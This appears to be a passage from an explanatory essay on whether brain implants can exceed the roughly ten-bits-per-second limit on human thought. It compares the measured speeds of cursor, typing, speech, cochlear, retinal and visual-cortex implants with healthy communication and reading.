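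Psychologists more often propose that decisions compete for a shared central resource, where goals, memories and information from the senses come together. But it is hard to say what that resource is. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic simulation of a decision circuit that has only 2,000 nerve cells and reproduces many results from experiments on monkeys. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimeter of cortex. A fruit fly needs fewer than 200,000 nerve cells for everything it does, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 flies. So a shortage of cells can't be why people make one decision at a time.

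But the small circuit may leave out the most demanding part of the task. It simulates a simple choice, whereas Yue's participants had to connect arbitrary colors to arbitrary fingers after brief instructions. Zheng and Meister suggest that much of the prefrontal cortex might reroute information as people switch between tasks, such as the 45 brief subtasks involved in making tea. A related idea is that the prefrontal cortex contains thousands of small modules for such subtasks, but they call this very speculative.

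Other researchers think the bottleneck comes with the flexibility of human thought. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* (2024) describes the hypothesis that people struggle to multitask because their brains reuse the same representations for different tasks, which lets them apply what they learn in one task to another. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) argues that symbolic thought needs a central hub, because symbols have to work regardless of which sense they came from, and that separate lines of reasoning can't pass through the hub at once. It calls the bottleneck a "constitutive feature" of symbolic thought in the human brain rather than an incidental limitation to engineer away. If ideas like these are right, a device that let people make many decisions in parallel might make their thinking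 less flexible. Both ideas describe what a bottleneck might be good for, but neither yields a figure of ten bits per second.

### Whether engineering could get past the limit

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American, for *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He said nobody really knows why the limit exists, though he suspects evolutionary history is the reason.

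Serruya is more definite in the essay *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*. He argues that the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord, the rhythm of eye movements and the electrical properties of nerve cells limit the brain's throughput to 100 or 200 cycles per second. He regards these constraints as part of how the whole system computes, not as isolated bottlenecks that better hardware could remove. He also writes that a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink "remains a bonobo", noting that bonobos have eyes, ears and hands similar to those of humans but different brains.

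The timing argument doesn't produce a limit of ten bits per second. If the brain resolved only one bit in each of Serruya's cycles, it would reach 100 or 200 bits per second, and it could resolve more by working in parallel. The fibers of the optic nerve have similar timing, and together they can carry up to 100 million bits per second. The bonobo example is a good reply to the idea that a faster link would by itself make people smarter, but it doesn't address Musk's claim about unexpressed thoughts.

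Nobody knows what causes the bottleneck, so researchers can't rule out a way around it. But for the same reason, engineers don't know which cells an implant would have to record or stimulate to let two decisions proceed at once.

Jiang's objection, that the existing measurements come from people using natural bodies and outputs, also applies to the refractory period, because Yue's participants still had to move their eyes and fingers. But the objection is weaker here than it was for typing, because the delay arose while their fingers were free. Some of the evidence for serial thought also involves hardly any movement. Chess players would benefit greatly from exploring several lines of play at once, yet Zheng and Meister report that even grandmasters consider moves one at a time. At a party, people follow one conversation and lose the others, although their ears pick up all of them.

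So the bottleneck probably lies where an implant that reads intended movements can't remove it. A device that read possible responses before the person had chosen among them would get its data sooner, but the person would still have to confirm which one they meant. Reaching Musk's target of 1,000 bits per second would take a hundred streams of decisions at ten bits per second each, or one stream a hundred times faster than a typist's. The second stream that Jia's participants managed ran at less than a thirtieth of the typist's rate.

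## Implants that read the brain: have more electrodes made people faster?

An implant that reads intended movements sends a user's decisions to a computer without going through the muscles. If slow hands and voices limit people's speed, users of these implants should eventually outpace healthy people at the same tasks. Researchers have measured users' speed mainly by having them pick targets with a cursor or produce text.

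### Picking targets with a cursor

In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017) tested three people in a trial of the BrainGate implant. Two had ALS and one had a spinal cord injury. Each had one or more arrays of 96 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, and steered a cursor by attempting or imagining movements.

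In the main test, the screen showed 36 squares in a 6 × 6 grid. The computer marked one at random and the participant had to select it. Pandarinath and colleagues scored the test by its achieved bit rate:

(correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time × log₂(N − 1)

N is the number of squares. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, because someone typing would have to spend a selection on the backspace key to undo the mistake. Using N − 1 instead of N leaves one square out of the count, as if it were that key. Suppose someone makes 48 correct selections and 4 wrong ones in a minute. The net number is 44, and each is worth log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits:

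44/60 × 5.13 ≈ 3.8 bits/s

The formula penalizes errors heavily. Someone who picks the wrong target half the time scores zero, even though each selection from a panel of eight targets would still carry about 0.6 bits of mutual information.

The three participants averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. The best previous result for a paralyzed person using an implant was 0.93. The fastest participant, the man with the spinal cord injury, then tried a 9 × 9 grid and averaged 4.2, which is presumably the record that Musk later said Neuralink had doubled. He made fewer net selections per minute on the denser grid, about 39 instead of 43, but each one conveyed more bits, so comparing scores from different grids needs some care.

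One of the participants with ALS could still move her fingers, and did so while using the implant. When Pandarinath and colleagues asked her to keep her hand as still as she could, her finger movements shrank by a factor of 7 to 13. She found this harder, but her score stayed at 2.2 bits per second. Her muscles were evidently not limiting her speed, though at that rate the decoder probably was.

Neuralink's first user, Arbaugh, reached 8.0 bits per second in 2024 and later 9.51, according to ElonX. He plays Webgrid, the company's version of the grid task, every day. The public version has 30 × 30 squares, so each net selection is worth 9.8 bits. If he used a grid of that size, 8.0 bits per second would be about 0.82 net selections per second, compared with 0.66 for the 2017 record. The doubling in bit rate would then come mostly from better control, which let him hit much smaller targets,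 and only modestly from choosing more often.

By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 users. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one of them, Nick, passed 10 bits per second within his first week. The current record of 11.32 bits per second was announced in October 2026 along with new decoding software.

### Writing and speaking through an implant

In the 2017 trial, the participants also copied sentences by clicking on letters, without word prediction. The fastest participant averaged 39 characters per minute, or almost eight words. In 2021, an implant that decoded attempted handwriting reached 90 characters per minute. The website Live in the Future gives the implant's error rate as 5.9 percent of characters.

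The finger-typing implant that Mass General Brigham described was faster still. Its two users attempted 30 finger movements, each assigned to a key on an ordinary keyboard. One user reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). The other typed up to 47 characters per minute. Calibrating the implant took as few as 30 sentences. Smithsonian Magazine identifies the faster user as the one with ALS, but Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* and Live in the Future identify the one with the spinal cord injury. According to Tesla North, Neuralink had reported 40 words per minute in January 2026, two months before these results, from a participant who imagined typing with the fingers.

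Speech is a faster way to produce text. A 2023 implant that decoded attempted speech reached 62 words per minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but got 23.8 percent of the words wrong. If repairing each wrong word took one correct word, as the grid formula assumes, the net rate would be only about 32 words per minute.

The most useful speech implant so far belongs to Casey Harrell, who has ALS and received it at the University of California, Davis. Four arrays of electrodes record from his motor cortex as he tries to speak and to move a cursor. He had used the system almost every day for nearly two years when he and one of the researchers wrote *Living life through a brain-computer interface*. The system decodes his speech with 99 percent accuracy, and he can use it at home without a researcher present, according to UC Davis Health (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain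 implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he sends emails, browses the internet and works full time.

Live in the Future's estimates give a rough figure for Harrell's speed. The site puts the finger-typing implant at 5.8 bits per second for 22 words per minute, or nearly 16 bits per word, and Harrell's implant at 14.7 bits per second. If it counted his words the same way, he speaks at about 56 words per minute. That is no faster than the 2023 implant, but the error rate has fallen from almost one word in four to one in a hundred. If errors fell on words at random, a ten-word sentence would have no mistakes about 90 percent of the time, up from 7 percent.

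In September 2026, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease became the first person to speak in real time through the implant made by Paradromics. She answered open-ended questions and talked with her grandchildren by phone, according to Paradromics (2026). In earlier tests, she copied words that researchers chose.

### Why the cursor scores look higher

A cursor user at 11 bits per second is not communicating faster than Harrell. The grid formula assumes that every square is equally likely, which is true because the computer picks them at random, but English letters are far more predictable. At one bit per character, the estimate Zheng and Meister use for typing, handwriting at 90 characters per minute conveys only 1.5 bits per second. It would convey 7.1 if all 26 letters were counted as equally likely. The fastest finger typist conveys 1.8 bits per second at one bit per character, and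 9.0 if all 30 finger movements are counted as equally likely.

The 2017 record holder's results show that the gap comes from how bits are counted. On the 6 × 6 grid, he made about 43 net selections per minute and scored 3.7 bits per second. When he copied text, he typed 39 correct characters per minute, which is almost as many selections, but counting one bit per character gives 0.65 bits per second.

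The table converts text results to bits using Zheng and Meister's scale of one bit per character, or five per word, without subtracting errors. The rates for healthy people come from Pandarinath and colleagues, except the phone typing rate, which is a more recent figure from Live in the Future for people about the same age as the finger typists.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
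| Cursor implant, 2017 | 39 characters per minute | 0.7 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| Finger-typing implant, 2026 | 110 characters per minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger typing | 40 words per minute | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 words per minute | 5.2 |
| Harrell's speech implant, 2026 | about 56 words per minute | about 4.7 |
| Healthy person typing on a phone | 27 words per minute | 2.3 |
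| Healthy touch typist | 40 to 60 words per minute | 3.3 to 5 |
| Healthy person speaking | 90 to 170 words per minute | 7.5 to 14 |

Copying tests also slightly overstate an implant's speed, because the user doesn't have to decide what to write. The woman who could still move her fingers copied text at 28.6 characters per minute while keeping her hand still, but answered questions in her own words at 24.4 under the same condition, about 15 percent slower. That difference doesn't include any time she spent thinking about an answer before she turned the keyboard on. Composing the text took some of her time even at about one character every two seconds.

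### Compared with a healthy hand or voice

None of the speech implants is as fast as ordinary speech. Harrell's rate is between a third and two thirds of the healthy range, and the 2023 implant was only slightly faster, before counting its errors. The handwriting implant's 18 words per minute is near the top of the 12 to 19 that Pandarinath and colleagues cite for smartphone typing, but well below touch typing. The 2026 finger typist reached about 80 percent of the newer figure for phones. Neuralink's 40 words per minute is faster than the newer phone figure and matches slow touch typing, but an advanced typist is three times faster.

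Cursor control is the one task in which implant users have caught up with healthy people. Tesla North reports that Neuralink puts the range for healthy people using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants have exceeded that range. Antipov reports that Neuralink considers 11.32 bits per second better than most people without a movement disorder can do. He also warns that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting.

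*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* illustrates the problem. In it, Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026) tested 48 healthy people and found average mouse rates of 6.03 bits per second when the targets lay along a line and 5.17 when they lay in a circle. Set beside those numbers, a Neuralink user at 11.32 seems to be about twice as fast as a healthy hand. But Pino and colleagues used a version of Fitts's measure, which gives each movement

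log₂(distance ÷ target width + 1) bits

On a 30 × 30 grid, two randomly chosen squares are about 16 squares apart on average, so moving between them counts as about 4 bits. Webgrid scores the same click at 9.8 bits because it counts every square the player could have chosen, in any direction. Pino and colleagues also timed only the movement, whereas Webgrid's clock keeps running while the player finds the next target.

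A rough conversion makes the two results comparable. At 5.17 bits per second, a 4-bit movement takes about 0.8 seconds. Adding a quarter of a second to notice the target and react gives about one click per second, or between 9 and 10 bits per second on Webgrid. That is within Neuralink's range for healthy people, and it means the record of 11.32 is probably about a fifth higher than an ordinary mouse user's score, rather than twice as high.

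Practice also affects the comparison, because Arbaugh plays every day and most healthy people have never seen the game. According to ElonX, the best score by anyone at Neuralink is 17.1 bits per second on a 35 × 35 grid. If that was with a mouse, as seems likely, the best implant user is about two thirds as fast as a practiced mouse user. Implant users have therefore passed the average healthy person at this one task, but none has clearly passed the best healthy players.

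A further improvement may come from a mode Antipov describes, in which Neuralink's software tries to identify the intended target from brain activity and moves the cursor there at once, so the user doesn't have to steer. Someone who could select a correct target every half second this way would score about 20 bits per second on a 30 × 30 grid. That would be higher than any score reported for a hand, though still within the range of Zheng and Meister's survey, and it would show that steering had been slowing users down. To reach the megabit per second that Musk forecast, the user would have to select more than 100,000 correct squares every second.

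Devices that stay outside the skull remain far slower. Pino and colleagues gave the same 48 people a commercial headband called Brainfingers. With it, they averaged 0.35 bits per second on the line and 0.43 on the circle. Brainfingers responds mostly to muscles and eye movements. Its users tensed their jaws to click, tensed or relaxed their foreheads to move the pointer up or down, and glanced sideways to move it across. They had about an hour of training with the headband, compared with a lifetime of using their hands, so they might have improved with practice. But the result doesn't support the idea that a headband can already replace the mouse for a healthy person.

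Researchers at Meta have done better with text by using a magnetic brain scanner. Their AI decoded sentences that healthy volunteers had memorized and typed, and got an average of 29 percent of the characters wrong (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*). Because the volunteers were typing, a keyboard would have recorded the same sentences faster and almost without error. The method may eventually help people who can't type and don't want surgery.

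An implant can be useful to patients even if it is much slower than the communication of healthy people. In a survey of people with ALS cited by Pandarinath and colleagues, 59 percent said they would be satisfied with an implant producing 10 to 14 characters per minute. Even the slowest of the three participants in 2017 was in that range, and Harrell is now about 20 times faster.

### What more electrodes do

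Neuralink users' speeds have not risen in proportion to the number of working electrodes. Arbaugh reached 8.0 bits per second with at most about 150 of his 1,024 electrodes working, or 15 percent. The company's second user had about 400 working, or 39 percent according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. If speed rose in proportion, 400 electrodes would give about 21 bits per second, nearly double the best score of any Neuralink participant since.

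Comparisons between different implants are less informative. Live in the Future calculates that Paradromics gets a rate per electrode about 50 times Neuralink's. But it compares Paradromics's sheep experiment with people picking targets using Neuralink's implant, a comparison Paradromics also made. The site's figures for two BrainGate systems make a better comparison, because both have 256 electrodes. One lets its user type 22 words per minute, and the other lets its user speak at about 56. The movement the person attempts evidently makes a large difference, even with the same number of electrodes.

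Adding electrodes should bring diminishing returns if they all pick up the same intended movement, each with its own independent noise. Averaging four times as many electrodes halves the noise, which adds at most about one bit to each independent reading of the movement. Going from 1,024 electrodes to 25,000 would therefore add at most a little over two bits per reading, even if the implant recorded millions more bits of raw data. Electrodes that pick up something new, such as the intended movement of another finger or of the tongue, can add more, but the user must have a use for the extra movements.

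More electrodes are still worth having for people whose output is slow, because fewer errors mean less time spent on corrections. Better recordings can also help a decoder tell similar sounds apart, which it must do to handle a vocabulary of 125,000 words instead of a short list of commands. Jiang gives robotic limbs as another example. A simple implant may distinguish only left, right, click and stop, while one with better signals can estimate the path, speed and force of a movement and let the user correct it along the way.

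Extra electrodes also help when some fail or their signals drift. The signals from individual nerve cells shift over time, so a decoder trained on one day's recordings gradually becomes less accurate. A decoder that relies on hundreds of cells can lose a few without much harm. The arrays themselves can last for years. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026) reports that in 14 people, most arrays continued to provide signals from which researchers could decode intended movements, for up to 7.3 years.

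Software can achieve some of the same gains. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, without labels for what they were trying to do. The model learned which patterns in the recordings stay stable and passed the decoder a steadier version of the signal. Antipov reports that some decoders then worked for weeks instead of days, and that some users needed ten minutes of calibration per week instead of per day. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a similar approach that used 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans and improved decoding on eight tasks. For someone who depends on an implant all day, an extra hour of reliable use each week may matter more than a higher peak score.

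Higher capacity can also shorten delays. A decoder needs enough data to interpret a signal reliably, and a low-capacity device takes longer to collect it. In the benchmark Paradromics used, its implant achieved more than 200 bits per second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, and still more than 100 when the company cut the delay to 11 milliseconds. A shorter delay makes a synthetic voice or robotic arm feel more like the user's own, but it doesn't increase the number of decisions the user makes.

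### Signals, states and what the user confirms

Jiang separates three levels of information that are often all called "bandwidth". The lowest is the raw signal that the electrodes record. Above it are the brain states that a decoder can tell apart, such as preparing to reach, paying attention to a sound, or noticing an error. The highest is what the person expresses, which Jiang restricts to content they recognize, confirm and are willing to take responsibility for. An improvement at one level can help the next, but each level carries less information than the one below it.

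Better electrodes and decoders could still improve the middle level a great deal. Jiang compares an advanced implant to a side-channel probe, a tool spies use to learn what a machine is doing from its incidental signals instead of its output. A decoder might detect that someone is tired, is about to reach for a cup, or dislikes a proposal they have not yet commented on. None of these is a message, because people sometimes cancel movements they have prepared, decide against replies they have formed, and keep their reactions to themselves.

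Decoders can now recover some of the meaning of language that people only hear or imagine. Jiang points out that a speech implant therefore has to separate the words a user is trying to say from words they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. This separation is fairly natural in Harrell's case, because he attempts to speak, and the attempt shows that he means to say the words. An implant that read silent thought would lack this cue, so the user would need some other way to mark the words they wanted to send, and would have to make another decision each time they did so.

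Defenders of the bandwidth argument could reply that good prediction makes most confirmations unnecessary. Jiang agrees that prediction can increase speed, since the decoder can predict a word early, correct its own errors and require fewer selections from the user. The finger-typing implant already passes its output through a language model for this reason. But the gains depend on context, and a reply of two or three words gives the model little context for its predictions.

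Suppose an AI drafts a 20-word reply from a user's brain activity and the earlier conversation. Speaking the reply at 56 words per minute would take about 21 seconds, while reading the draft at an ordinary 233 words per minute would take about 5. If the user speaks the reply whenever the draft is wrong, drafting saves time overall as long as more than about a quarter of the drafts are right. Offering more drafts to choose from has limited benefit, because reading eight would take 41 seconds, about twice as long as speaking the reply.

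Even if the AI's drafts were perfect, a user who checked every word could not send text faster than they could read it. Reading speed is about four times Harrell's speed, or about 19 bits per second at five bits per word. More electrodes would not raise this limit, because it is set by how fast the user reads. The user could go faster by approving drafts unread, or by approving only the gist. But the AI would then be choosing the words, so the word count would be a poor measure of how much the user had communicated.

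The same problem affects the measurement of errors. Researchers know what the implant should produce when a participant copies a sentence, but only the Paradromics participant could tell whether it had correctly produced what she meant to say to her grandchildren.

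## Implants that send signals in: how fast can a person take in information?

A merger would need communication in both directions, because someone who sends thoughts to an AI quickly still has to understand its replies. In either direction, a device can carry far more signal than a person understands or can use.

Natural vision has the same gap. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Researchers recorded seven types of cell in the guinea pig retina, calculated about 875,000 bits per second for the whole retina, and scaled the result up to the roughly one million fibers of the human optic nerve. A person reading a page takes in 28 to 45 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's estimate, or about 19 at an ordinary reading speed. Even the highest of these figures is less than 1/200,000 of the retina's output. Feeding more signal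 into the optic nerve would therefore not make anyone read faster, unless the eye is what limits their reading speed.

### Speeded reading and listening

Researchers can test what limits reading speed by presenting words faster. Speed readers reach about 60 characters per second but understand less, so Zheng and Meister estimate that their true rate is well below 60 bits per second. Skimmers also choose what to skip, so it is hard to know what would happen if every word arrived faster.

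For *A Temporal Bottleneck in the Language Comprehension Network* (2012), Vagharchakian, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues scanned people's brains while presenting spoken and written sentences at five speeds. The sentences were intelligible at 60 to 100 percent of their natural duration, challenging at 40 percent and unintelligible at 20 percent. Normal speech runs at about 150 words per minute, and people can follow about 400. At five bits per word, those rates are 12.5 and 33 bits per second. If the sentences originally ran at 150 words per minute, the unintelligible versions ran at 750, or 62 bits per second.

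In the brain areas devoted to hearing or sight, activity rose and fell in proportion to the length of the sentence. Vagharchakian and colleagues conclude that comprehension has its own speed, and that words arriving faster wait in a buffer, located mainly in frontal areas of the brain. Once the buffer is full, people stop understanding. If this is right, words delivered to the hearing areas by an implant would run into the same limit as words from a loudspeaker.

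People can learn to exceed this limit, however. In *How can audiovisual pathways enhance the temporal resolution of time-compressed speech* (2013), Hertrich, Dietrich and Ackermann describe blind people who have learned to follow text-to-speech software at more than 16 syllables per second, and in some cases about 20. Normal speech has about six. The 400 words per minute that most people can follow is only about nine syllables per second, assuming 1.4 syllables per word, the average in Kamper's audiobooks.

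Hertrich and colleagues agree that the ear is not the obstacle, since the auditory cortex can track the rhythm of very fast speech. They cite a finding that ordinary listeners understand compressed speech much better when it contains regular silent gaps, which make the syllables arrive less often without lengthening the sounds. Blind listeners who can understand very fast speech without the gaps show activity in parts of the visual cortex, and Hertrich and colleagues propose that these areas help by marking when each syllable begins. That explanation is a hypothesis, but the skill is well established, and people who lost their sight late in life can acquire it too.

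The table converts these speeds to bits at five bits per word.

| Way of taking in English | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to narration | 160 | 13 |
| Ordinary reading | 233 | 19 |
| Speeded sentences, still understood | about 400 | 33 |
| Trained blind listeners | about 690 | 57 |
| Speed reading, with reduced comprehension | 700 | 58 |

A trained listener can therefore take in language at more than four times the pace of narration. This large gain comes from practice and free software, and it is evidence against treating ten bits per second as a fixed limit on comprehension. But 57 bits per second is still far below the 1,000 Musk hopes for.

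### Cochlear implants

The most successful devices that send signals into the nervous system are cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve of deaf people. Baranauskas (2014), in *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?*, puts users' speech recognition at about 10 bits per second, citing work by Dunn and colleagues. According to Baranauskas, the first users, in the 1950s and 1960s, could make out some sounds but no speech, and probably took in a few bits per second.

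A modern cochlear implant has only about 12 to 22 electrodes, while a healthy auditory nerve has about 31,000 fibers. So few electrodes can convey speech because the inner ear is laid out by pitch, with high notes at one end and low notes at the other, and because speech sounds differ in their broad pattern of loudness across pitches. An "s" is strong at high pitches, and an "oo" at low ones. The implant's processor splits sound into bands of pitch, and each electrode stimulates the place that matches its band, more strongly when the band is louder. A listener who misses a sound can often guess it from the rest of the sentence.

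Telephone engineers rely on the same redundancy. Xie and Alanwar report that CD-quality sound delivers 705,600 bits per second to an ear, and that telephone systems compress this to between 4,750 and 23,850 bits per second, a reduction of at least 96 percent, while keeping speech intelligible.

Music comes through much worse. If 22 electrodes divided five octaves evenly, each would cover nearly three semitones, so neighboring notes would often stimulate the same place and sound alike. Speech in a noisy room is hard to follow for a related reason. A second voice adds loudness to the same bands as the first, and the implant delivers the sum without the fine pitch detail that normally helps people tell two speakers apart.

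More channels could improve both, which would matter a great deal to users. They would not make conversation much faster, because users already receive most of what the speaker sends. Baranauskas estimates that slow speech carries 7 to 15 bits per second, so an implant user who follows it at 10 bits per second is limited mainly by the person talking. The cochlear implant shows that an artificial channel can come close to the input rate of a natural one for speech, but it provides no evidence that an artificial channel can exceed that rate.

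### Retinal implants

Zheng and Meister tested their argument against implants for the blind. They called retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful", because after decades of work every recipient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

The PRIMA implant, a newer device, has done better. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested it in 38 people with an average age of 79. All had an advanced form of macular degeneration, a disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells at the center of the retina and leaves side vision intact. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the processed image into the eye as near-infrared light. The implant is a chip 2 millimeters square under the retina. Its 378 pixels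 turn the light into electrical pulses that stimulate the retina's surviving cells.

The projector refreshes the image 30 times per second. If each pixel could only be on or off, the chip would deliver

378 pixels × 1 bit × 30 frames/s = 11,340 bits/s

Shades of gray would increase this rate several times over. Either way, it is a small fraction of the 10 million bits per second that a healthy retina sends, but many times what anyone gets from reading.

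After a year, Holz and colleagues could test 32 of the participants. Of these, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before, and the average gain was about 25 letters, or five lines. At home, 27 of the 32 could read letters, numbers and words.

Much of this depends on a zoom function. Without it, the participants' average acuity was 20/417, so they had to stand 20 feet from a letter that someone with normal sight could read from 417 feet. That is worse than 20/200, the threshold for legal blindness in the United States, and almost exactly the limit set by the size of the pixels. With zoom and other image processing, some participants read letters as small as 20/42.

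Zooming enlarges the letters but doesn't increase the amount of signal. At a magnification of 12, the same 378 pixels show 1/144 of the area they cover without zoom. The chip is about 20 pixels across, and the smallest legible letter needs about five, so at most three or four letters fit side by side. A sighted reader takes in seven to nine letters at each glance. This difference probably makes PRIMA users read slowly, but Holz and colleagues measured the size of letters people could read, not words per minute, so the trial gives no rate in bits per second.

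The trial had no control group, and Science Corporation, which makes PRIMA, designed it and analyzed the data. Half the participants had at least one serious adverse event, mostly within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those early problems cleared up within two months. A questionnaire about how poor sight affected daily life showed no change. Holz and colleagues note that the study was too small to detect a difference in the questionnaire results, and that the questions may not suit people with such low vision.

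The benefit seems to last. Science Corp. (2026) reports an average gain of 29 letters after three years, but it could measure only 18 of the original 38 patients, and the missing ones may have done worse. PRIMA is on sale in Europe, and the company has raised $400 million to expand there and prepare a US launch (Stan, 2026, *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*). Zheng and Meister's description, "altogether unsuccessful", was right about the devices available when they wrote but is now out of date.

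### Implants in the visual cortex

PRIMA needs a working optic nerve. For people without one, researchers stimulate the visual cortex directly, which makes the person see spots of light called phosphenes. Results so far are much cruder than PRIMA's.

Surgeons have given a third volunteer an implant with 544 electrodes, developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology (Laws, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, 2026). Its developers compare the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander. The implant doesn't let people read, recognize faces or do without a cane, but the developers hope it will help with tasks such as finding objects. In another trial, a blind woman saw phosphenes from 88 of 96 electrodes and, after training, could recognize some letters, such as I, L, C, V and O (*Review of brain-computer interface technology in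 ophthalmology*, 2026). If those five letters were the only options and equally likely, each correct answer conveyed 2.3 bits. Users of a third system, with 60 electrodes, could locate fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar (*Advances in neuroprostheses*, 2026).

Neuralink has not yet reported human results for its own version, Blindsight. Musk has announced the first implantation is near (Delgado, 2026, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*).

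The Illinois implant has more electrodes than PRIMA has pixels, yet its users see far less. Where a signal enters evidently matters at least as much as how many channels carry it. PRIMA passes its image to cells near the start of the visual pathway, so the rest of the retina and the brain can process it almost as usual. The Illinois implant sends signals to the visual cortex, bypassing much of that processing. Zheng and Meister describe this region as about 10,000 modules, each with roughly 100,000 nerve cells that work out a full set of features for one small patch of the scene. An electrode that excites many of a module's cells at once produces a spot of light rather than an edge or a color. Even with one electrode per module, the implant's 544 electrodes would reach only about 5 percent of the modules.

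Progress in these trials can also be hard to interpret. *The unexpected sight* (2026) describes a participant who had been completely blind for more than three years. After the stimulation experiments began, he regained some natural sight and used it, rather than the implant's signals, to read large letters and words.

### Describing a scene and seeing it

Zheng and Meister propose that blind people use a camera and a computer that describes the scene aloud. They argue that a sighted person never extracts more than about ten bits per second from a view, so the device needs to convey only the important information, such as which people and objects are present and where. Speech can carry that much, since naming one of 1,000 objects and one of eight directions conveys 13 bits, and saying "chair, left" takes less than a second.

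For reading, there is a strong case for text-to-speech software over visual-cortex implants. No such implant lets its user read a page, while ordinary text-to-speech software delivers 160 words per minute or more to anyone who can hear. Trained listeners take in several times that.

The proposal is weaker where the user doesn't know in advance what will matter. A sighted person may use only ten bits per second, but they choose which ten by moving their eyes. With a spoken description, the computer makes most of that choice, or the user has to spend time asking. Similarly, television viewers absorb little of the picture, but all of it has to be sharp because the broadcaster can't know where each viewer will look. PRIMA users keep some freedom to choose what they look at, because they can explore the projected image with their eyes without turning their heads.

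Paradromics, Angle's company, makes a different objection in *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*. It argues that reading a description of the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it. It also returns to Angle's carnival game. Suppose a computer tells a blind player "It's a cat", the player answers "Left", and a robotic arm throws the ball. The player has made the same one-bit choice as before but has lost the fun of the game.

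This is a good reason to build implants with many channels, and the ceiling argument doesn't rebut it, because behavioral rates don't measure the richness of an experience such as seeing a grandchild's face. But the objection supports restoring lost senses. People with healthy eyes and ears already have such experiences, and the objection gives no reason to think they would understand more per second with an implant.

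Restoring a sense can also help a person perform a task. Jiang cites an experiment in which stimulating the brain to produce sensations of touch improved a user's control of a robotic arm. The implant restored some of the information that a healthy hand supplies.

### How much a person can learn in a lifetime

A book of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits at five bits per word. A one-megabit-per-second link could transmit it in half a second, while an ordinary reader needs about seven hours. People who hope to upload knowledge want learning to be as fast as transmission.

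Zheng and Meister estimate that a person could learn at most just under 4 gigabytes in a lifetime, assuming a century of nonstop learning at ten bits per second. This gives a sense of what an implant that sends signals in would have to beat. They describe their imaginary learner as working at the limit of a speed-cards champion, but the champion's rate was 17.7 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. Their highest figure for reading, 45 bits per second, would give 18 gigabytes.

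The brain seems able to store far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that the strengths of its roughly 100 trillion connections could hold at most 50 terabytes, thousands of times any of these totals. They consider this a vast overestimate, because most combinations of connections wouldn't make a working brain. Still, storage space probably doesn't limit how fast people learn.

The 4-gigabyte limit rests on the assumption that everything a person learns from experience passes through the same slow stage that typing and memory contests measure. In a calculation that Xie and Alanwar cite, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much data as the text in the largest AI training sets. That may be too high, since 10 million bits per second for twelve waking hours a day gives a total of about 8 × 10¹³ bytes. If everything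 the child learned had to pass through the slow stage at ten bits per second, the total would be at most 79 megabytes, a million times less.

The amount the child keeps must lie between these numbers. LeCun's number is a count of the signal that reaches the brain, most of which is repetitive, so it doesn't measure learning. But a four-year-old has learned what thousands of things look like and how they move, mostly without trying, and nobody has measured how many bits that took. The limit is therefore more reliable for what people deliberately memorize than for everything they learn.

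If people do absorb more than ten bits per second without noticing, then information can enter memory without passing through the serial bottleneck, which would be mildly encouraging for the idea of uploading. It would also mean that information from the eyes and ears already takes this route.

### Uploading skills and facts

Jiang argues that nobody could copy a skill from one person to another like a file. A pianist's playing depends on the size of the hands, the control of each muscle, the feel of the keys and years of correcting mistakes. A pattern of brain activity from one pianist would work in someone else only if it matched all of these in that person. Similarly, someone learning to ride a bicycle keeps wobbling, feeling the wobble and correcting it until brain, body and bicycle work together. Jiang concludes that a skill is a stable way of coordinating one particular body with its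 surroundings, and that practice produces this coordination.

The argument is convincing against direct copying. It is weaker against a device that calculates a new pattern for each recipient. However, such a device would need an extremely detailed model of the recipient's body, and the recipient would probably still need practice to correct the model's errors. The argument also applies less clearly to skills that hardly involve the body, such as mental arithmetic.

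Evidence from PRIMA suggests that even simple signals take time to learn. The chip's 378 pixels did not change, but only 20 of 35 participants had gained at least ten letters six months after surgery, compared with 26 of 32 after a year. Healing or greater skill with the zoom may explain some of the improvement. But if people need months to make full use of a coarse picture, it seems unlikely that they could use an uploaded skill at once.

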